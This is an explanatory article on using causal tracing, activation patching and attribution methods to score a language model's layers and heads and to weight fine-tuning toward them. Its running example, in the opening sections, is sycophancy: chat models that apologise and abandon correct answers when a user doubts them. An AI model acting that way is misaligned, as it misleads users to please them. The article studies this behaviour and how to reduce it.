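# Using causal tracing to decide which parts of a language model to fine-tune

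## What fine-tuning changes, and why its location might matter

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. Developers use it to teach the model a task, or to strengthen or remove a behaviour. It usually treats every layer of the model the same. In a smaller line of research, researchers first use causal tracing (swapping internal activations between runs of the model and recording how the output changes) or a related method to find which parts of the model produce the behaviour they want to change. They then train those parts faster than the rest, train only those parts, or use the measurements to protect parts from change. Researchers disagree on whether any of these approaches beats ordinary fine-tuning, and much of the disagreement stems from how these models are structured and what a training step does to them.

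### Layers, heads and the residual stream

Almost all current large language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, has 28 layers, and OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96.

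Every layer contains a set of attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron, which some papers call the feed-forward network). Attention heads move information between positions, so a head at the end of a prompt can use information from a word two hundred tokens back. The MLP handles each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Many researchers think of MLPs as where a model stores facts and of heads as what moves information around, but this is only a useful rule of thumb.

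Heads and MLPs add their output to the vector and do not replace it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of ways to act on the insides of language models, write a layer as two additions, leaving out the normalisation steps:

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \sum_h \text{head}^{l,h}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

Here $x^l$ is the vector that arrives at layer $l$, and $h$ runs over the heads in that layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a logit, a raw score, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

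Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, a researcher can remove or replace a single head's contribution and leave the other terms of the sum alone, although later layers will read the altered stream and respond to it. Addition also means that a behaviour can arise in one layer and be corrected in another. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, and they saw hints that certain heads and neurons do this. So training could in principle remove a behaviour by teaching layer 25 to cancel what layer 12 wrote, without changing layer 12.

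### What a training step does

To fine-tune a model, a developer collects prompts together with the answers the model ought to give. The loss measures how far the model is from giving them. For each token of the desired answer, one takes the probability that the model assigned to it and computes the negative logarithm; a token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. The gradient then holds one number per weight: the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A training step moves every weight a small distance the other way,

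$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $g$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. When Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, fine-tuned all 13 billion weights of Llama-2-13B Chat, a conversational model from Meta, they started with a learning rate of 0.000005 and let it fall to zero over 120 steps. The learning rate is usually the setting that matters most in a training experiment, according to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, a guide from an AI company that offers fine-tuning as a service.

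Uniform fine-tuning trains every layer at the same learning rate, but the layers still end up changing by different amounts. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the steps so that most weights move by roughly the learning rate each time. Weights whose gradients keep pointing the same way travel far, while others move back and forth around the same value. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) distinguishes how much fine-tuning changes a layer from how much the model depends on that layer. The model may depend heavily on a layer that fine-tuning hardly alters, and it may be able to do without a layer that changes a lot.

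Fine-tuning changes a weight if doing so lowers the loss on the training examples, whether or not that weight helped to produce the behaviour, and regardless of what else it does in the model. This is why it might help to choose which weights to fine-tune.

### LoRA

Training every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, and each fine-tuned copy is as big as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which has since become the standard one. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices:

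$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number such as 8 or 16. The constant $\alpha$ scales the matrix added to $W_0$. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original at the first step. $A$ and $B$ make up an adapter, and the rank sets its size.

In RoBERTa-base, an older model with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, an attention matrix holds 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights, while a rank-8 LoRA adapter for it holds only 8 × (768 + 768) = 12,288. Adapting two such matrices in each layer takes 294,912 trainable numbers, which matches the 0.3 million that Hu and colleagues report. Full fine-tuning trains 125 million. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, Hu and colleagues' LoRA model averaged 87.2 and the fully fine-tuned one 86.4.

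Later work has mostly confirmed that LoRA loses little compared with full fine-tuning. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, though its best learning rate was about ten times higher. Placement mattered in those experiments, but only between types of component. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the MLPs alone, even when the attention adapters had slightly more parameters (0.25 billion against 0.24 billion in Llama-3.1-8B). That result is in slight tension with methods that train only attention heads, and it is a reason not to use the rule of thumb about facts and wiring to decide what to train.

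Under LoRA, uniform fine-tuning also means using the same rank in every layer. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) question this practice in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*. They see no obvious reason to adapt all layers equally if some matter more than others when the model runs.

### Turning a behaviour into a number

Researchers need a way to measure the behaviour before they can do any of this. Suppose a user asks a factual question and the model answers correctly. The user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then apologises and gives a wrong answer. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user seems to believe.

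One can count how often a model gives in when challenged. Chen and colleagues put this challenge to Llama-2-13B Chat and found that it wrongly admitted a mistake in 99.92% of cases and abandoned its correct answer in 81.11%. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, made a similar count on true/false questions. Their model's answers flipped under pressure 23% of the time before training and 4% after. The 81% and 23% are not comparable, because the models and questions differ. Developers ultimately care about counts like these, but they are poorly suited to finding which parts of the model are responsible. Each count requires whole conversations, and a small intervention on one attention head may make the model slightly more likely to stand firm without changing any answers.

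For that purpose researchers want a behaviour metric that moves smoothly and needs only one pass through the model. Chen and colleagues look at the moment just after the challenge and compare the logits of two possible openings, "Apologies" and "Yes" (as in "Yes, I'm sure"):

$$F = \frac{y_{\text{Apologies}}}{y_{\text{Apologies}} + y_{\text{Yes}}}$$

Suppose the logits are 18 for "Apologies" and 12 for "Yes", which makes $F$ 0.60. If replacing one head's output lowers the first logit to 17, $F$ falls to about 0.586. The head's score on this prompt is that relative drop, 2.3%. $F$ is computed from raw logits, so 0.60 is not a probability. With the original gap of six between the logits, the model would open with "Apologies" about 400 times as often as with "Yes".

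The metric also counts only apologies and ignores the answer that follows. By the counts above, Llama-2-13B Chat apologised in nearly every case but gave up its correct answer in about four out of five. A model that never apologised would get an excellent value of $F$ but would be useless when its first answer was wrong. Chen and colleagues allow for this in their training data, where the model keeps correct answers and revises incorrect ones. *A Few Bad Neurons*, a 2026 paper on sycophancy, takes a related precaution by separating the detection of sycophancy from the attempt to reduce it, so that a better detector is not mistaken for a better remedy.

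### The proposal

With a metric in hand, the proposal takes three steps. Score the components by intervening on each in turn and recording how far the metric moves. Convert the scores into training weights, which say how strongly each part will train. Then fine-tune with those weights in place. For a layer $l$ the update becomes

$$\theta_l \leftarrow \theta_l - m_l\, \eta\, g_l$$

where $m_l$ is the layer multiplier. Setting it to 1 everywhere gives back uniform fine-tuning, and setting it to 0 freezes a layer. Zhang and colleagues file both options, freezing the other weights and giving the located ones a higher learning rate, under the name of targeted optimisation.

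Zuo and colleagues follow the same order. They take about 30 sample prompts by default, silence the attention block and the MLP of each layer in separate runs, and record how much the probability of the model's top prediction for the next token changes. They keep the layers with the largest changes, 8 out of 28 in their main experiments, and put LoRA adapters only there, which cuts the number of adapter parameters by a factor of 3.5. Scoring takes 20 to 62 seconds on one A100 GPU, so compute time is not a major obstacle at this scale.

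The method's weak point is using the scores to set the training weights. A score measures how much the behaviour changes when part of the current model is silenced, whereas a training weight is a guess about where a change will help most. The two may not agree, because a layer with a low score might still learn to cancel the behaviour through what it adds to the residual stream.

Supporters say that fine-tuning only selected parts of the model will change the target behaviour more for the same training data. They argue that if the gradient can update only the parts that produce the behaviour, training has to remove it at its source and cannot instead create a shortcut elsewhere that happens to fit the examples.

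They also promise fewer side effects, the changes that fine-tuning causes in abilities or behaviours other than the one it targets. These can be large. After Chen and colleagues fine-tuned all of Llama-2-13B Chat against sycophancy, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, fell from 33.89% to 25.32%; when they trained only 64 attention heads on the same data, it came out at 35.48%. Benchmarks catch only the abilities that somebody thought to test, so researchers often add a broader measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after training:

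$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the two sets of predictions, and $t$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is computed on ordinary web text. It is zero if fine-tuning has not changed the predictions on that text, and it grows as they move further from the originals, whether or not the change does any harm.

A low figure on either measure is not enough to show that the location of training matters. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA applied to the whole network also causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, though it still causes some. A method that trains a few chosen heads differs from full fine-tuning in both where and how much it trains, so comparing the two cannot show which difference caused the result.

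Researchers hold roughly four positions. Chen and colleagues favour training only the components that cause a behaviour. Zuo and colleagues, among others, score whole layers to decide which to train and which to protect. Sceptics distrust localisation as a guide to training, and cite *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which found that causal tracing gave no insight into which MLP layer was best to edit to overwrite a stored fact. Others agree that layers differ but choose among them with signals that take less computation, such as the size of gradients or activations, because the computation needed for causal scoring, as Zhang and colleagues note, grows in proportion to the number of components.

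## How causal tracing scores layers and components

Causal tracing grew out of mediation analysis, which statisticians use to separate the routes by which a cause produces an effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that patients treat with aspirin, and the aspirin may affect the disease. The aspirin is then a mediator, and the part of the drug's effect that passes through it is the indirect effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to language models. It treated a change in the prompt as the drug, the model's prediction as the outcome, and each attention head or neuron (one number in an internal vector) as a possible mediator.

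Their case was gender bias in GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio $y$ of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect of the change is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure how much of it passes through a mediator $z$, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave $z$ the value that it takes when the prompt has "man":

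$$\text{indirect effect}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y(\text{nurse},\; z = z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1\right]$$

The average covers 2,873 sentences (17 templates times 169 professions). Researchers can run the model twice on the same sentence and change only $z$, whereas a medical researcher can never see the same patient both with and without the drug.

### The three runs

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) turned this into a procedure they named causal tracing. They wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, retrieves facts such as the city where the Space Needle is. For each fact, they ran the model in three ways.

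1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown". The researchers record every internal activation and the probability of the right answer, "Seattle". Call it $P_{\text{clean}}$.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the same prompt, but the researchers add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to $P_{\text{corr}}$.
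3. In the restored run, the noise stays. At one token $i$ and one layer $l$, the researchers overwrite the activation with its value from the clean run and let the model compute everything after that point as usual. The probability is now $P_{\text{rest}}(l,i)$.

The differences between the runs give the total effect (TE) of the noise and the indirect effect (IE) of the restored activation:

$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corr}}, \qquad \text{IE}(l,i) = P_{\text{rest}}(l,i) - P_{\text{corr}}$$

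Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.80 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, and restoring one layer's activation raises it to 0.45. The total effect (TE) is 0.70 and the indirect effect (IE) is 0.35, so restoring the activation recovers half of the lost probability. Many researchers report this fraction, IE/TE, as the score. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that grade answers during training, uses a similar normalisation, in which 1.0 is the whole effect.

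The fraction depends on the metric. On a log-odds scale, the same three probabilities give a recovery of 56% instead of 50%. The fraction is also unstable when the corruption has little effect. If the noise lowers the probability only from 0.12 to 0.10, a change of 0.01 in the restored probability changes the recovery by 50 percentage points. Meng and colleagues therefore used strong noise, with a standard deviation three times that of the token vectors. With noise a third as strong, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs was too small to tell the mediators apart.

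"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" reports effects averaged over 1,000 facts that the model already knew, with ten samples of noise for each. The total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Effects were also strong in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there.

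### Restoring and removing

Restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient, that is, whether its clean value is enough to bring the behaviour back in a run that is otherwise damaged. One can also go the other way, starting from the clean run and inserting the corrupted value at one place. This tests whether the activation is necessary. With $F$ for the behaviour metric and $a$ for the activation, the two scores are

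$$\text{restoring: } F(x_{\text{corr}} \mid a \leftarrow a_{\text{clean}}) - F(x_{\text{corr}})$$

$$\text{removing: } F(x_{\text{clean}}) - F(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a \leftarrow a_{\text{corr}})$$

Chen and colleagues' head scores for sycophancy are of the removing type.

The two tests can give opposite scores. Suppose a behaviour requires two heads, so that the metric is 1 when both are intact and 0 otherwise. Restoring either head alone in the corrupted run leaves the metric at 0, so both heads score 0. Corrupting either head alone in the clean run destroys the behaviour, so both score 1. If instead either head is enough by itself, restoring one fully recovers the behaviour, and both score 1. Corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works, so both score 0.

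*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a small circuit that recognises the words "Nobel Peace". A head in the first layer passes on information about "Nobel", and a neuron in the next layer combines it with "Peace". Removing clean activations one at a time identifies the head, the neuron and the two words' input vectors, since the circuit needs all of them. Restoring clean activations one at a time identifies only the neuron, because its output already contains the result of everything before it, while no earlier part can restore the behaviour alone.

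Redundancy of the either-head kind occurs in real models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It found backup heads that copy the name into the output only after someone disables the heads that normally do it. A removal test on the normal heads will therefore understate what they contribute. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that a patching effect does not show that a component is necessary or that it is the only one that would work, and supports testing in both directions. A developer who trains only the components that a removal test found may leave the backups unchanged.

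### Zero and mean ablation

Patching needs pairs of prompts. Where there is no natural second prompt, researchers can ablate, which means overwriting the component's output with a fixed value:

$$\text{zero ablation: } a \leftarrow 0, \qquad \text{mean ablation: } a \leftarrow \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x' \in D} a(x')$$

Here $D$ is a set of reference prompts, and the score is again the fall in $F$. Zuo and colleagues' layer scores belong to this family.

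Wang and colleagues object to zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on a head's average output, so removing it can make them fail for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being studied. Zero ablation also gave them noisy results. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes only what varies across those prompts, so what the score measures depends on which prompts are chosen. In Wang and colleagues' test sentences, one name always appears twice, and the model uses the repetition to work out the answer. Averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead. They did this separately for each template to keep the grammar constant.

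### Path patching

A head in layer 3 may matter only because a head in layer 9 uses its output. Ordinary patching credits the early head with everything that changes downstream, whatever the route. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, isolates the route from a sending head $h$ to a chosen set of receivers $R$. It takes four forward passes:

1. Run the model on the alternative sentence, with the three unrelated names, and record the activations.
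2. Run it on the original sentence and record the activations.
3. Run the original sentence again, with $h$ set to its value from step 1 and every other head held at its value from step 2. The MLPs recompute. Record the values that this gives for the receivers, $R^{(3)}$.
4. Run the original sentence a last time with the receivers set to $R^{(3)}$ and everything else free to respond, and read off the metric.

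$$\text{effect}(h \to R) = F(x) - F(x \mid R \leftarrow R^{(3)})$$

Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 blocks every route that passes through another head. The metric was the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", which averages 3.56 in the intact model. Each result is an average over more than 200 sentence pairs.

Wang and colleagues first used the end of the residual stream as the receiver to find heads that directly affect the output. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head) pushed the output toward the correct name, while 10.7 and 11.10 pushed it away. They then used the helpful heads' queries, which determine which words a head reads from, as receivers and found four more heads upstream. They continued working backwards in this way until they had a circuit of 26 heads.

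### Estimating the effects from gradients

All these methods need at least one new forward pass for every component. Attribution patching replaces those passes with a gradient. Fix the prompt and treat the metric as a function $F(a)$ of one activation, with everything before it unchanged and everything after it free to respond. A Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

$$F(a_{\text{corr}}) = F(a_{\text{clean}}) + (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a_{\text{clean}}} + O\!\left(\|a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}}\|^2\right)$$

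Dropping the last term leaves an estimate of the patching effect:

$$F(a_{\text{corr}}) - F(a_{\text{clean}}) \approx (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a_{\text{clean}}}$$

If an activation is (2.0, 1.0) in the clean run and (0.5, 1.5) in the corrupted run, and the gradient is (0.4, −0.2), the estimate is (−1.5)(0.4) + (0.5)(−0.2) = −0.7. Two forward passes give the clean and corrupted activations, and one backward pass gives the gradient at every activation, so a researcher can score all components at once. To estimate the effect of restoring a clean activation, the researcher uses the gradient from the corrupted run and subtracts the corrupted activation from the clean one.

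Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to connections between components and called the result edge attribution patching. Because a later component $v$ reads a sum to which an earlier component $u$ has contributed one term, the score of the connection is the change in $u$'s output $z_u$ times the gradient at $v$'s input:

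$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u^{\text{corr}} - z_u^{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial F}{\partial\, \text{input}_v}$$

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, not counting MLPs, and three passes are enough to score them all. Syed and colleagues ranked connections by the absolute value of this score and compared the top-ranked ones with circuits that other researchers had found by hand. Averaged over three tasks, the ranking recovered the circuits better than an automated method that uses real patches. Individual scores are less reliable. On one task, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects. Syed and colleagues recommend using the gradients to discard most connections, then using real patches to examine the rest.

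The formula gives every component a score of zero if the metric is the KL divergence from the clean model's predictions. That divergence is at its minimum of zero in the clean run, so its gradient there is also zero. Using a logit difference as the metric avoids this problem.

A subtler failure is saturation. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on editing what models know, explains that a fully active neuron can have a gradient near zero even when the output depends on it. Suppose the metric rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, and is flat after that. The clean value is 3 and the corrupted value 0. Patching lowers the metric by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero too. (The same paper writes the edge score as activation times gradient. This is, up to its sign, the first-order estimate of zero ablation, not of swapping in a corrupted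 value.)

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by looking at the slope all the way along. For a single activation, the fundamental theorem of calculus makes this exact:

$$F(a_{\text{corr}}) - F(a_{\text{clean}}) = (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}})^\top \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\big(a_{\text{clean}} + t\,(a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}})\big)\, dt$$

In the example, five evenly spaced points between 0 and 3 have slopes of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the estimate is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, close to the true −1. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced, replaces the single gradient with such an average. It moves the model's input in steps between the corrupted and the clean prompt and averages the gradients at each connection, so one set of passes covers every connection. The identity is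 then no longer exact, because all the other activations change too. On many tasks, EAP-IG found circuits that reproduced the full model's behaviour better than those from the plain gradient, though circuits from real patching sometimes did better than both.

### What the scores cost

The table lists the number of passes each procedure requires for $N$ components and one pair of prompts (one prompt for ablation), and then for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

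| Method | Passes for $N$ components | 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, restoring or removing | $N + 2$ forward | 146 forward |
| Zero ablation | $N + 1$ forward | 145 forward |
| Mean ablation | $N + 1$ forward, plus one for each reference prompt | 145 forward, plus reference prompts |
| Path patching to one set of receivers | $2N + 2$ forward | 290 forward |
| Attribution patching, by component or connection | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, 1 backward |
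| EAP-IG with $m$ points | about $m + 2$ forward, $m$ backward | 7 forward, 5 backward ($m = 5$) |

A backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass, so attribution patching requires about as much computation as four forward passes, regardless of the number of components.

Unless the model is very large, a developer who wants only a layer multiplier has little reason to accept the errors of a gradient estimate, because the estimate saves little time on whole layers. Zuo and colleagues' 28-layer model has 56 attention blocks and MLPs, so real patching takes 57 passes per prompt, including the intact run. Thirty prompts take 1,710 passes, which is consistent with a scoring time of about a minute or less. A full causal trace of a single ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL takes 4,800 passes, because each of 480 positions is restored under ten samples of noise. For connections,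 Syed and colleagues found that real patching took too much compute even in GPT-2 small.

### From a grid of scores to one score per layer

A layer multiplier needs one number per layer, while tracing produces a score for every prompt, token and component. Training cannot make use of the token dimension at all, because a layer applies the same weights at every token. If layer 15 matters only at the last token of a subject, raising its learning rate still changes how it processes every other word. The scores have to be collapsed, for example as

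$$S_l = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\; \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{layer } l} \; \max_i \; s(x, c, i)$$

where $s(x,c,i)$ is the score of component $c$ at token $i$ of prompt $x$. Each operation in this formula is a choice, and other choices can produce a different ranking.

The most important choice is what goes into $s$. Meng and colleagues' figure of 8.7 points comes from restoring the residual stream after layer 15, so it measures how much of the answer is present by that depth rather than what layer 15 contributed. Restoring the stream at the last token of the last layer always recovers the answer completely, whatever that layer does. Scoring the layer itself requires patching what its attention heads and MLP add to the stream.

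When Meng and colleagues restored one layer at a time, they found almost no effect. They had to restore ten consecutive layers together, from four below the layer in question to five above it. At the last subject token, this recovered up to 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. The MLP peak at layer 17 is therefore the joint effect of restoring layers 13 to 22, and a multiplier read off that curve would credit layer 17 with the effect of all ten.

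The result also depends on whether one picks the best location before or after averaging over prompts. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer to about 8.5%. Restoring a window of MLPs at the best fixed location raised it to 15.0%. When Meng and colleagues picked the best location separately for each prompt, the average was 23.6%. Some of the difference arises because the important token varies between prompts. In "Windows Media Player", for example, it is "Windows" and not the last word. But the largest of several hundred noisy scores will also be high by chance, even if none of the locations matters much.

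Adding up the scores of a layer's heads can hide their importance, because positive and negative effects cancel. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, two heads in layer 10 have opposite effects: head 10.0 pushes the model towards the correct name, and head 10.7 pushes it away. Their scores can cancel in the sum, making the layer look unimportant even though both heads strongly affect the answer. Summing absolute values prevents this, but no longer separates heads that produce the behaviour from heads that suppress it. Vig and colleagues instead patch all the heads of a layer at once, which measures the layer's net effect directly.

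Attention and MLPs can also be scored separately. In *KUDA*, a method for removing unwanted knowledge from a model, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the three-run procedure to attention outputs, MLP outputs and whole layers, measuring the probability of the answer's first token. They look for layers whose MLPs have a large effect, because they think MLPs store the knowledge, and slide a window over neighbouring layers to decide which ones to train. The window makes sense because Meng and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of an MLP builds up over several layers.

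### Why layer scores do not add up to the total effect

One might expect the normalised scores of all layers to sum to 1, so that a layer with 0.2 is responsible for a fifth of the behaviour. They do not. In the earlier example of two heads the total effect is 1, but the two scores sum to 0 or to 2, depending on the test and on whether the model needs both heads or either. For two components the gap is the interaction term

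$$I_{ij} = E(\{i,j\}) - E(\{i\}) - E(\{j\})$$

where $E$ is the effect of patching the components in the set. With more components there are also interactions among three, four and so on.

Residual stream scores overlap across layers. The stream after layer 16 contains nearly everything that was there after layer 15, so restoring either one recovers much of the same probability, and adding the two scores counts it twice. When components are redundant, adding their removal scores instead understates their combined effect. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still performed well when they disabled any single MLP except the first, so the other eleven would each seem nearly useless if scored separately. But the model could not do the task when they disabled all eleven together.

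Vig and colleagues compared the sum of neurons' separate effects with their joint effect. In GPT-2 small, the separate effects on the he-to-she ratio summed to 4.0, while patching all neurons together had an effect of 112.3. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. Some of this gap probably comes from the metric. If each of two neurons doubles the ratio, each has an effect of 1, but together they quadruple it, which is an effect of 3. On a logarithmic scale, their effects would add. For attention heads, tested on a different set of sentences, the sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by only 0.7% to 11.3%.

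### Tracing several components at once

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, doubt that even heads are additive. They computed $I_{ij}$ for pairs of heads in layers 6, 8 and 9 of GPT-2 small and found clear interactions in both directions. This is compatible with the small gaps that Vig and colleagues saw, since positive and negative interactions can cancel in a sum over all heads. But they do not cancel when one selects a few heads. Yan and colleagues therefore look for the set of at most $S$ components that has the largest effect together:

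$$\max_{b \in \{0,1\}^N} E(b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i b_i \le S$$

where $b_i = 1$ means that component $i$ takes its value from the altered prompt. Trying every set is hopeless, as 144 heads allow about 770 trillion sets of ten. The usual shortcut, top-$k$ selection, takes the components with the highest separate scores. It needs $N$ patched runs and ignores interactions. Greedy selection adds whichever component helps most given those already in the set, and needs about $N \times S$ runs. Vig and colleagues had used both, and found that ten well-chosen heads matched the effect of all 144.

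Yan and colleagues let each $b_i$ take any value between 0 and 1, which mixes the component's current output $a_i$ with its output $a_i'$ from the altered prompt:

$$\bar a_i = (1 - b_i)\, a_i + b_i\, a_i'$$

They can then search by gradient descent on

$$\frac{1}{1 + E(b)} + \lambda_1 \sum_i b_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i b_i (1 - b_i)$$

The fraction falls as the joint effect grows. The $\lambda_1$ term favours small sets, and the $\lambda_2$ term, which is largest at $b_i = 0.5$, pushes each value towards 0 or 1. All values start at 0.5, both penalties grow during the search, and the search stops when no more than $S$ values exceed 0.5. The method is closely related to attribution patching. If every $b_i$ is 0, the slope of $E$ with respect to $b_i$ is $(a_i' - a_i)^\top \partial E / \partial a_i$, which is the attribution score. But the algorithm recomputes the slope at every step with the other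 components partly switched, so the slope reflects interactions between components.

For attention heads, the gain over separate scores is modest. On a set of gender-bias sentences with GPT-2 medium, the best tenth of the heads had a joint effect of 0.191 under top-$k$ selection, 0.203 under the new method and 0.208 under greedy selection. The new method took 1.6 minutes, compared with 2.8 for top-$k$ and almost six hours for greedy selection, which ran until it had chosen 40% of the heads. For the smallest set of heads in Llama-3.2-1B, top-$k$ reached 0.450 and the new method only 0.366, although Yan and colleagues say that their method beats top-$k$ at every size for attention heads. The overlap they report for GPT-2 small means that joint search and top-$k$ shared only about 60% of their heads when each selected a fifth of the total.

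For MLP neurons, the differences are enormous and harder to interpret. In GPT-2 medium, the best 5% of neurons by separate scores changed the he-to-she ratio by a factor of about 100, while the set from the joint search changed it by a factor of 68 million. Yet replacing "nurse" with "man" in the prompt has an effect of only 116 in that model, according to Vig and colleagues. Because the jointly chosen set pushes the model far beyond its response to the altered prompt, it is a doubtful guide to which neurons produce the bias in ordinary use.

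Searching heads and neurons together also fails, because neurons far outnumber heads (24,576 to 384 in GPT-2 medium) and the search picks almost only neurons. Yan and colleagues solved this by treating each layer's MLP as one component. In LLaMA-13B, an older open model from Meta, a search for ten components on small arithmetic problems returned eight heads and the MLPs of layers 5 and 6.

The search shows only whether a component is in the selected set, but setting a multiplier requires a numerical value. One way to get a value is to count the selected neurons in each layer, but the resulting profile then depends on the selection method. When selecting 5% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium, the joint search chose more from the first layer, while top-$k$ chose more from later layers.

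## How scores become learning rates, gradient weights and masks

Suppose a developer has one causal score $S_l$ for each of a model's $L$ layers. The simplest way to use the scores is a top-$k$ mask, which trains the $k$ highest-scoring layers and freezes the others:

$$m_l = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_l \text{ is among the } k \text{ highest scores} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Zuo and colleagues use a mask of this sort when they choose 8 of 28 layers to train. The cut-off can be arbitrary, because the eighth-ranked layer trains at the full rate while the ninth-ranked layer is frozen, even if their scores differ by less than the noise.

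Learning rates proportional to the scores avoid the cut-off:

$$m_l = \frac{S_l}{\bar S}, \qquad \bar S = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} S_j$$

Dividing by the mean score $\bar S$ makes the multipliers average one, so the average learning rate stays at $\eta$. If a model's four layers score 0.02, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.08, the mean is 0.125 and the multipliers are 0.16, 0.80, 2.40 and 0.64, so layer 3's learning rate is fifteen times layer 1's.

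That is a lot of weight to put on four noisy measurements. A developer who trusts the scores only partly can mix them with uniform weights:

$$m_l = (1-\rho) + \rho\,\frac{S_l}{\bar S}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ the multipliers become 0.58, 0.90, 1.70 and 0.82. They still average one, but layer 3 now trains only about three times as fast as layer 1. Setting $\rho$ to 0 gives uniform fine-tuning.

### Choices the formula hides

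Scores can be negative, because some layers suppress the behaviour. If layer 4 scored −0.08 instead of 0.08, its multiplier would be −0.94, and training would change that layer in the direction that increases the loss. Positive and negative scores can also cancel out, which brings the mean close to zero and makes the multipliers very large. Replacing negative scores with zero freezes those layers, while taking absolute values trains them as fast as layers that promote the behaviour equally strongly. For a developer who wants less sycophancy, absolute values seem the better choice, since strengthening a layer that already opposes sycophancy is one way to reduce it.

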